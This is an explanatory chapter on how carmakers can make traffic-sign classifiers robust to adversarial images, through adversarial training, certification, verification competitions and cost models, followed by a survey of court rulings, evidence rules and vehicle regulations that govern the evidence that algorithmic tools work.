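A carmaker has two technical ways to make its sign classifier harder to fool with small changes to a picture. It can train the classifier on pictures altered to fool it, or choose a classifier for which it can be proved that small changes won't change its answer. Both methods usually make the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the carmaker also has to consider how often attacks are likely.

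### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's settings, the internal numbers *θ*, to make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the loss that remains after an attacker has changed every example in the most harmful way the threat model allows:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

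Here *L* is the loss, *x* a training picture, *y* its correct label and *δ* the attacker's change. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with formulating the method this way. In practice, it works like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Keep the settings fixed and search for the most damaging permitted change to each picture, usually with several small gradient steps. If a step moves a number by more than *ε*, pull it back to the limit.
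3. Calculate the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the settings slightly to reduce that loss.
5. Start again with a new batch. The adjusted network has different weak points, so the old attacks are out of date.

If step 2 uses ten gradient steps, each round takes about eleven runs of backpropagation instead of one. The network trains against a strong attack, but the search may miss the strongest one.

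An invented example shows why this can reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose a classifier can tell stop signs from speed limit signs by their shape, which is right 90% of the time. It can also use a faint pattern across 10,000 pixel values. Each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.005 above a midpoint for stop signs and 0.005 below it for speed limit signs, and varies independently of the others with a standard deviation of 0.25. A single pixel is almost useless, but adding up all 10,000 gives the right answer 97.7% of the time.

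Ordinary training would make a classifier rely on the pattern. But an attacker can reverse the pattern by changing every value by 0.01, less than three brightness steps, which cuts the classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. The same attack can't change the shape of the sign, so adversarial training would make the classifier rely on the shape, even though that gives only 90% accuracy on ordinary pictures.

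The same approach can prepare a model for distribution shift. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes a version in which the adversary changes the whole dataset within a set limit, instead of changing each example. This version suits courts better, because their data often shift even when nobody is attacking them. But it can't remove every problem. In New Mexico, for example, the same score apparently meant a higher risk in the First District than in the Thirteenth. No single table of probabilities could be right for both, so training for the First District would overstate the risk in the Thirteenth.

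### Defences that failed against new attacks

Many early defences looked good because their designers tested them only against existing attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples so that a system could reject them. Attackers who knew how each method worked could defeat all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

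One defence is a second network trained to tell attacked pictures from ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of attacks by someone who didn't know it was there. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single mathematical function, and their attacks on it succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than those that fooled the unprotected classifier. On small colour photographs, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, it had to reject 40% of ordinary pictures to catch 70% of attacks, which would make it impractical in a driverless car.

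Researchers now expect a new defence to withstand attacks designed specifically to break it. They also test it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks assembled by Croce and Hein. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models, they found that the published robust accuracy was often more than 10 percentage points too high. AutoAttack's results are themselves only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy.

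### How accurate robust models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each test. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of photographs, 32 pixels wide, sorted into 10 and 100 classes.

| Pictures | Permitted change | Best ordinary model | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack |
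|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 brightness steps per value | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 distance of 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 brightness steps per value | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 brightness steps per value | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Adversarial training clearly helps, since the undefended ResNet-50 described earlier had a robust accuracy of 0% on ImageNet. But the best defended model still misclassifies 38% of ImageNet pictures when an attack alters them in ways most people would barely notice. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, so better results may be possible now.

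Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary one exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the two often have different designs. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same design where one existed. On ImageNet, where all 30 robust models had an exact match, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. The average loss was 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 models meant to resist changes of up to 8 brightness steps, and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100.

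Some theorists have argued that this trade-off is unavoidable, while others think better training can remove most of it. The loss of accuracy has shrunk. The robust ImageNet models published in 2019 classified an average of 62.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. One robust model even beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from the original training recipes and not from later, improved ones.

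### Passing ranges through a network

A certificate proves what a failed attack can't, that no attack within one set of permitted changes would work on one input. The most common way to get a certificate is bound propagation, which passes whole ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers.

Take a toy network with two inputs, *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.2, and suppose an attacker can move each by up to 0.1. The network calculates two intermediate values and a score:

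*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*s* = *h*₂ − *h*₁

It outputs "stop sign" if *s* is above 0.05. Since *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, *h*₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and *h*₂ between 0.5 and 0.9. The score is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A score of 0 would give the wrong answer, so this calculation doesn't prove that the output is "stop sign" for every input in the range.

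The range is too wide because the calculation treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as if they could vary separately, although both depend on the same inputs. The true score here is *s* = 2*x*₂, which is never below 0.2. One remedy is to split the range of *x*₁ in two and repeat the calculation for each half. If *x*₁ is between 0.4 and 0.5, the score is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If it is between 0.5 and 0.6, the score is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Both minimums are above 0.05, which proves that no permitted change can alter the answer.

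Dividing the problem this way is called branch and bound. Proofs can take a long time because each round of division can double the number of cases, so 30 rounds could produce about a billion. The best tools divide less often because they bound each intermediate value with linear functions of the inputs instead of a fixed range.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* credits to Cohen and colleagues, avoids analysing the inside of a network. It makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The network classifies each copy, and the most common answer wins. If *p*₁ is the probability of the top answer and *p*₂ that of the runner-up, no change with an L2 size below *R* can alter the result of the vote, where

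*R* = (*s*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse-normal function. It converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With *s* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01,

*R* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16.

The formula works because moving the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. With only two possible answers, the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If 99% of the copies are on the correct side, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, or 1.16 when the standard deviation is 0.5. The picture has to move that far before the vote is tied, and at least as far for any other boundary with 99% of the copies on the correct side.

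A radius of 1.16 is small for a large picture. It is smaller than both changes measured earlier, which were shifting every number by one brightness step (L2 size 1.52) and adding one white dot (1.73). In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the same radius would cover a shift of about five brightness steps in every number.

More noise increases the radius only if the network can still recognise the picture. A standard deviation of 0.5 is already half the range from black to white. If doubling it to 1 lowered *p*₁ to 0.8 and raised *p*₂ to 0.2, the radius would fall to 0.84.

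The defender has to estimate *p*₁ from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, the 3/*n* rule used earlier for mileage gives 95% confidence that other answers have a probability below 0.3%. The radius is then about 1.37. With 100,000 unanimous copies it would be about 2.0, so a hundred times as much computing increases the radius by less than 50%. A car needs its answer within a fraction of a second, which limits how many copies it can classify.

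### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that an answer won't change, not that it is right. A classifier that answers "stop sign" to everything would get a perfect certificate for every picture. Researchers therefore report the share of test pictures that are both correctly classified and certified. Like robust accuracy, that share is only an average over the test pictures.

The measure of size also excludes many changes that matter. A sticker changes some pixels by far more than a brightness step or two, and nightfall changes nearly all of them. Enlarging the permitted change to include night doesn't help much. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that the permitted set would then also include images that no camera could produce, and a network could fail on those without being unsafe.

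They tried describing the weather directly. In a driving simulator, they took pictures from the same position in clear conditions and in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended each pair:

*x*(*s*) = clear picture + *s* × (disturbed picture − clear picture), with *s* between 0 and 1.

Here *s* measures the strength of the disturbance, so the proof involves one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues used bound propagation to calculate how far a small network's steering could drift at every strength, and compared this with the drift that would take a car out of its lane. On one road, a single calculation covered 133 camera positions in minutes. It found conditions in which a network trained only in clear weather failed. Checking only the two ends of the range wasn't enough, because the worst steering could occur between them.

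This is much closer to what a road-safety engineer needs than a guarantee about brightness steps, but it is still far from representing real driving. The simulated car drove at a constant 20 mph, the study left out junctions, and a half-and-half blend of a clear picture and a foggy one may not look like light fog. The researchers also tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy pictures fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog. This is an example of the problem Wing left open of how to trust the description of the world on which a proof depends.

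A certificate for a classifier also doesn't cover the rest of the car. Waymo's software drove around school buses because of how it predicted and planned, so certifying every label would not have prevented this. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a competition for tools that verify a neural network together with the system it controls, where each output affects the next input. Such proofs address the right problem, but they need a mathematical model of everything the network controls.

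The PSA's failure-to-appear score needs none of these methods, because checking all 24 possible records fully proves what the formula does.

### The state of verification in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP tests how well tools can prove properties of neural networks. Each case consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. A tool can prove the claim, find a counterexample (a permitted input for which the claim is false) or run out of time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 cases, about 95% of the main track. The table shows its results on four benchmarks, two of them from outside the main track.

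| Network | Input numbers | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

These results show how analysis gets harder as networks grow, but they aren't rates of robustness, because the designers of some benchmarks removed the easiest cases. The tools can fully analyse a small network with five inputs, but they leave a third of the questions about a modest image classifier unanswered. The vision transformers, a type of network common in modern image systems, had only two or three layers and correctly classified only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best standard model.

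The traffic-sign results matter most for cars. The three networks were a simplified type meant for low-power computers, and two of them correctly classified more than 95% of ordinary German test signs. The robustness test used three pictures per network and five sizes of permitted change, making 45 cases. The tool found a counterexample, meaning a permitted change that altered the network's answer, in 43 cases and did not prove the network robust in any. Nine cases allowed only the smallest change, presumably a single brightness step, and at least seven of those had a counterexample. Nine pictures are a small sample, and the networks had apparently had no adversarial training. Even so, the results clearly show that a network can score well on ordinary tests and still have almost no resistance to attack.

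Verification tools can also be wrong. One benchmark contained 50 false claims whose counterexamples the designers had hidden. One tool reported proofs of 12 of these claims, and another reported proofs of 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had designed the test. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, a tool that can use a method with only probabilistic guarantees reported 190 of the 200 claims as true. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools' results must conflict on at least 19 claims.

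*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, up from seven the year before. α,β-CROWN won again. A new standard format lets people state more complicated claims, including claims about several networks at once. The organisers also tightened the rules on counterexamples. In 2025, some had worked on one computer but not on another because the two rounded numbers differently. Proofs often assume exact arithmetic, so a certificate that holds only narrowly may fail on a car's computer. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

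### When a robust model is worth its cost

Most companies don't need robust models, according to Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI ethics. They argue that attacks are rare, that attackers usually have easier options, and that a less accurate model makes extra mistakes every day. Their cost model makes this precise:

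- *A* is the accuracy of the ordinary model.
- *z* is the accuracy lost by making it robust.
- *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- *c*ₙ is the cost of an ordinary error, and *c*ₐ the cost of an error caused by an attack.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. The average cost per input is then:

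Ordinary model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*

Robust model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*)

Robustness adds *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z* in ordinary errors and saves *c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) in successful attacks. The two models cost the same when

*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z* = *c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*).

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to *z* = *Ap*. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, *z* is 0.0095. The robust model therefore has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. In general,

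*z* = *A* × *c*ₐ*p* / (*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*).

The table applies this to other cases, again starting from 95% accuracy.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack error, relative to an ordinary one | Largest acceptable loss (percentage points) | Accuracy the robust model must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.95 | 94.05% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.000095 | 94.9999% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.095 | 94.905% |
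| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 8.6 | 86.4% |

In the third row, *z* is about 0.00095. Each attack is a thousand times as harmful as in the first row, but attacks are 10,000 times as rare, so the acceptable loss is a tenth as large.

Current robust models fall well short of that requirement. On ImageNet they lose 8.5 points of ordinary accuracy on average and classify only 46.7% of attacked pictures correctly, which is worse than Raff and colleagues assume. At those rates, if a successful attack did as much harm as an ordinary error, more than 15% of all inputs would have to be attacks before the average robust model reduced total harm. If one input in a million were an attack, each successful attack would have to do about 180,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. These numbers are only a rough guide for cars, because a classifier that only has to read road signs might lose less accuracy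 than one that sorts photographs into a thousand classes.

Even one attacked picture in a million is probably too high an estimate for cars today. At that rate, a car that classified ten pictures a second would meet an attacked one about once every 28 hours of driving, yet no one seems to have documented such an attack in traffic. But an error caused by an attack could do far more harm than an ordinary one. Most ordinary misreadings do no harm, because the car reads the sign correctly a moment later or has it on the map. An attacker would choose a sign that matters and try to make the error last.

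The model's weakest part is that it treats *p* as fixed, whereas attackers respond to what they learn. If someone published a sticker pattern that reliably hid stop signs from a popular car, *p* could rise within days. Raff and colleagues accept that the balance will shift as companies close off easier kinds of attack, and advise including robustness in long-term plans. For now, they prefer measures outside the classifier, such as simple rules that limit when a system relies on a prediction. They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions to put an upper limit on *p*. But by the 3/*n* rule, a company would have to check three million pictures and find no attack to show that *p* is below one in a million.

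### Cars that attackers can take apart

Raff and colleagues make an exception for models that a company gives to its users. They consider robust methods one of the few workable defences for these models, because a determined attacker can take the product apart and learn how the model works. Their evidence comes from an antivirus product called Cylance. Researchers bypassed its machine learning by extracting a list it used to avoid false alarms and adding text from that list to malicious files.

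Cars seem to fit this exception, since anyone can buy one and study it in a garage. Tencent's researchers did much the same when they attacked a Tesla's own neural network. The exception applies less well to robotaxis, because the operator keeps the cars and passengers get only short rides. But if someone stole the software, a robotaxi company would be in the same position as a carmaker, and Raff and colleagues treat stolen models as another case where robustness can help.

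Access to the software would make attacks more likely to succeed. Stickers that Wang and colleagues designed without it worked in 6.67% of their combinations of car, sign and attack. If full access raised that to 100%, successful attacks would become 15 times as common for the same number of attempts. If *p* therefore rose from one in a million to 15 in a million, and each attack still did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy would rise from about 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points. That is still far below the 8.5 points that robust ImageNet models lose on average.

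Access is also less useful for attacking cars than for attacking antivirus software. A criminal can test a malicious file thousands of times in private, send copies worldwide for almost nothing and make money from it. Someone trying to fool cars has to put an object beside a road, where others can see and remove it, and usually has little to gain.

A carmaker that trained a classifier for robustness would also have to choose the right attacks to train against. The models on RobustBench resist faint changes spread across a whole picture, which an attacker at the roadside can't easily make. To resist stickers, a classifier would need training on images of stickers seen from many distances and in different light. It might still classify a fake sign as real, and using a fake sign seems to be the easier attack on cars that store detected signs in memory.

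The exception is therefore a good reason for carmakers to attack their own classifiers, with full knowledge of the software, before they sell a car, but not yet a good reason to give up several points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues also recommend regular updates as a defence, since stickers designed for the old software may not work on the new version. But each update also makes a car's past mileage weaker evidence about the software now on the road.

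## What courts, regulators and standards ask for

A county may check its risk tool against local records, and a carmaker may attack its own sign classifier, even if no law requires it. A law that does require evidence must also establish who has to supply it. This matters most when the evidence is missing. If nobody knows how well a risk score predicts in a county, the score stays out of court if the county must prove it accurate, but is allowed in if the defendant must prove it inaccurate.

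### Testing and publishing court tools

The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) requires every local agency that scores defendants for a court to validate its tool at least once every three years, using its own latest data or, if it has none, data from a similar part of the state. The study must measure how accurately the tool predicts missed court dates and new crimes, and whether it is biased by gender, race or ethnicity. The agency must also publish each item with its scoring and weight, and may not choose a tool unless it can do so, which effectively excludes vendors who keep their weights secret.

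The law sets no minimum accuracy. Pennington County's failure-to-appear score, which has an AUC of 0.55, would satisfy it once someone had measured and published that figure. Counties face pressure from publicity instead. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* collects validation studies of four tools, along with annual reports that by law must include how often judges depart from a tool's recommendation.

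San Francisco's 2021 validation found that the failure-to-appear score was not equally well calibrated across racial and ethnic groups. The researchers advised working with the tool's developer on any changes and retesting every three years. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), a review by NAPSA, the professional association for pretrial agencies, summarises the validation. NAPSA's own advice is not binding. It recommends tools that are transparent, not-for-profit and locally validated, and opposes using them to keep people in jail or to impose burdensome conditions such as electronic monitoring.

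Four of the 17 validation studies that NAPSA lists found racial bias or disparities. In January 2024, NAPSA argued that no published study had yet called for a court to give up a tool for that reason. Zottola and colleagues have since come close by recommending that Pennington County stop using its failure-to-appear score to set release conditions.

Neither SB 36 nor NAPSA calls for checks for tampering. A validation study would reveal falsified records only if there were enough of them to make the predictions noticeably worse.

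### Secret scores and due process

Wisconsin put more of the burden on the defendant. Prosecutors there accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the rating as one reason for refusing probation. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he couldn't challenge a score whose weights were a trade secret.

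Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, rejected the appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Loomis had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, so he could correct any mistakes and argue that other facts made the scores wrong. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

Checking the answers is less useful than it sounds if nobody knows the weights, as Glenn Rodríguez found with question 19.

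Bradley restricted how judges use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely stay in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report must include five warnings for judges: the weights are secret, the scores describe groups and not individuals, some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, nobody had validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, and its developers didn't design it for sentencing.

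These limits don't fit together very well, because Bradley also lets judges use a low score to divert people from prison. If two people are heading for prison and only the one with the low score is diverted, the score has helped decide who is locked up. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* makes the related objection that there is no reason to use a score that has no effect on the sentence, and that the due process problem remains if it might have one. A defendant needs to be able to challenge any score that can change the sentence, even if the judge treats it as a check that usually changes nothing and only sometimes prompts a second look.

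The missing Wisconsin validation study shows how the burden of proof works. The court knew that nobody had done the study but still let judges use the score, with a warning. If the state had had to prove accuracy first, the lack of a study would have kept the score out. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

In Kansas, John Walls asked to see the results of his risk assessment and got only a cover page with general scores. A state appeals court ruled in 2017 that withholding the questions and answers violated due process. Together, the Kansas and Wisconsin rulings suggest that defendants are entitled to see their answers but not necessarily the formula.

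In 2018, Iowa's supreme court ruled on three cases about a sentencing tool but did not decide the defendants' constitutional objections, because the defendants had not properly raised them at sentencing (American Judges Association, *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, 2018). Justia's summary of *State v. Guise* states that using the tool did not violate due process, which seems to overstate the ruling.

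California's supreme court has since limited detention itself, in the case of Gerald Kowalczyk, who had tried to buy a $7 cheeseburger with a stranger's credit card. He had more than 60 previous convictions and scored in the highest risk category. A judge set bail at $75,000, which he couldn't pay, and then refused bail. He spent six months in jail, according to The Marshall Project's *Did the California Supreme Court Just Remake the State’s Bail System?* (2026).

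Chief Justice Guerrero (2026) wrote for a unanimous court in *In re Kowalczyk* that most defendants have a right to release before trial. To hold someone, prosecutors must show that the case falls within the California constitution's no-bail categories, most of which involve violence. A high chance of missing court is not one of those categories, so a failure-to-appear score can't by itself justify jail there, however accurate it is. The law firm Horvitz & Levy notes that courts may still set release conditions to guard against flight.

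Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research points out that New Jersey and Illinois already had similar systems. It is less certain whether practice in California will change. The same court ruled in 2021 that judges could not use unaffordable bail to detain people just because they were poor, but three years later UCLA researchers found no evidence that bail amounts or the pretrial jail population had fallen.

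### AI evidence at trial

In a federal trial, a party that presents an expert has to show that the expert's methods are reliable. For three years, a committee of judges and lawyers has considered whether to require the same when a party presents an AI system's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), sets out the latest draft of the proposed Rule 707. The party offering the output would have to notify the other side and show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. Showing this would ordinarily require an expert, though strong validation tests might be enough.

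A judge applying the rule would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them unless studies show that the system has a low error rate.

A COMPAS score with no local validation could easily fail this test. But federal evidence rules don't apply to bail hearings or sentencing, and most pretrial scores are used in state courts. Wisconsin's evidence rules don't apply at sentencing either, so Bradley did not consider whether COMPAS would qualify as expert evidence. Courts therefore use risk scores most in the decisions with the weakest rules about proving that the scores work.

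Rule 707 may never take effect. The Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" and argued that existing rules are enough, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Some civil and criminal litigators replied that judges are already accepting AI evidence at face value. The committee held the draft back in May 2026 for further study. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes how experts invited to the committee's October meeting struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by November officials were moving slowly towards shelving the project.

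A companion draft deals with deliberate fakes. A party that suspects a recording or document is a deepfake would first have to produce some evidence of this, and the other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it would not help a defendant if a clerk had falsely recorded that they missed a hearing.

### American cars and the Cybercab

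On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat driverless car with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The next day, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering about 1,000 of the cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026).

The inquiry came after the launch because no US regulator approves a new car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check later. The agency wants to see the data behind Tesla's certification and to know whether the company decided that some standards don't apply to a car without human controls. NHTSA is rewriting several of those standards, including those on brake pedals, wipers, lights and mirrors, but the old versions remain in force until it finishes. According to Axios' *Tesla's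 Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla and the government both want fewer regulatory barriers and may disagree mainly about the pace.

The answer will reveal little about how well the Cybercab drives. A car with every pedal and mirror the standards require could still miss stop signs, because no federal standard tests whether driving software recognises them.

A company whose car doesn't meet the standards can apply for a temporary exemption. It has to make a case to the regulator in advance, usually that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The exemption normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA (2026) sought comments until the end of September on interim guidance for exempting commercial driverless vehicles. A separate proposal (NHTSA, 2026) would drop the rule that an exemption covers only vehicles built after it takes effect,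 which could matter to companies that already have fleets.

Bad driving by driverless cars falls mostly under the law on defects. A manufacturer has to recall vehicles with a safety defect, but somebody has to find the defect first, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses, so the system depends on good data from the road. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA alleging dangerous gaps in the agency's collection of this data and accusing Tesla of promoting its driver-assistance software with misleading statistics.

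States can set additional requirements. California requires a company to get a permit before running driverless cars, and the state can restrict that permit, as it did when Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes.

### Proof before launch

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car needs government authorisation before anyone can use it as a self-driving car, and it must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government must write safety principles that aim for safer roads overall and for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Careful and competent drivers are a stricter benchmark than the human drivers in Waymo's published comparison, who include drunk and distracted ones.

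The requirement to drive legally covers failures that don't show up in crash statistics. Under the Act, driving legally means having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so a car that often drove past stopped school buses could fail even if it never hit anyone. Once a car is authorised, a named company also has to answer for how it drives. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, with pilots from spring 2026.

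The United Nations writes vehicle regulations that many countries, though not the US, use to approve new models. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, and requires them to avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver could have prevented. When another vehicle cuts in ahead, the regulation's guidance allows such a driver 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 to start braking. At 60 km/h, a car covers about 19 metres in that time.

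A UN working group agreed on a broader regulation for automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to the full vehicle forum for a vote that June. The regulation relies on several kinds of evidence because no such formula could cover everything that happens on a city street. The manufacturer has to show that it manages safety competently, present a safety case, test the car on tracks and roads, and report on the car's performance in service.

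The European Union's approval rules for fully driverless vehicles, in place since 2022, suggest a target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a vehicle meets this target from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph, nearly three times Waymo's total. No manufacturer can collect that much driving data before launch, so manufacturers have to rely on other kinds of evidence.

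### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a large claim into smaller, testable ones and should also list what would prove the argument wrong. The fragment below uses invented numbers.

| Part | Stop-sign recognition |
|---|---|
| Claim | On city streets in daylight, the car misses fewer than one in a million of the stop signs it approaches. |
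| Argument | The car misses a sign only if the map and the camera both miss it, and each misses fewer than one in 1,000. |
| Evidence | A survey found all of 3,000 randomly chosen signs on the map. The camera recognised the sign on all of 3,000 test approaches. |
| What would defeat it | The map and the camera tend to miss the same signs, the streets change after the survey, or somebody tampers with a sign that isn't on the map. |

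Three thousand trials without a miss support a miss rate below one in 1,000. If the map and the camera each meet that rate and fail independently, the car would miss fewer than one sign in a million, which would take three million approaches to show directly. But suppose the signs missing from the map are mostly temporary ones at roadworks, which are often half hidden, and the camera misses one in 50 of those. The car would then miss about one sign in 50,000, 20 times the claimed rate, even though the evidence for each rate is accurate.

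An assessor who spotted this would ask for camera tests on temporary signs. A certificate for the classifier would help only against the small image changes it covers. The claim concerns only real signs that the car misses, so the safety case would need another claim about the car stopping when it shouldn't, such as for a fake sign.

### What each standard adds

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle should contain. It includes long lists of hazards that engineers might forget, and it requires an assessor who is independent of the people who built the case. It also requires the company to check after launch that its assumptions still hold. If unmapped signs became more common, for example, the company would have to revisit the argument above. UL 4600 does not set a pass mark for driving, and US law doesn't require companies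 to follow it.

Older safety standards for cars deal mainly with faults, such as a broken camera or a software bug. But a classifier can misread a sign when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers failures like this, where the system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown. Waymo's car entering the flooded road in San Antonio is the sort of case the standard is meant to cover. Cybersecurity threats are left to other standards.

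In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) describe a further difficulty with learned software in aircraft. Aviation engineers normally write down everything a program must do and trace each line of code to one of those requirements. Nobody can list every way a runway might look, so developers train a network on millions of pictures instead, and no one can trace a number inside the network to a requirement. Vidot and colleagues think the basic legal duty, to work safely in all foreseeable conditions, can stay as it is, but that manufacturers must change how they show they have met it, for example by proving that their pictures represent those conditions well enough.

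ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, guides engineers in turning a safety goal for the whole car into requirements for a learned component and its data, and then in collecting evidence that the component meets them. A PAS is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. The document mainly covers unintentional errors and shortcomings.

Deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity rules. UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires manufacturers to show an approval authority that they can identify and manage cyber threats throughout a vehicle's life. A related standard, ISO/SAE 21434, describes how to analyse those threats. The regulation's list concentrates on threats such as hacked servers, false messages and corrupted software updates. Putting a sticker on a stop sign doesn't involve breaking into a system,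 so the regulation doesn't clearly require a defence against it. In the US, NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance does mention altered road signs, but it is voluntary.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is one of the few laws to name adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, include measures against corrupted training data, tampered components and adversarial examples.

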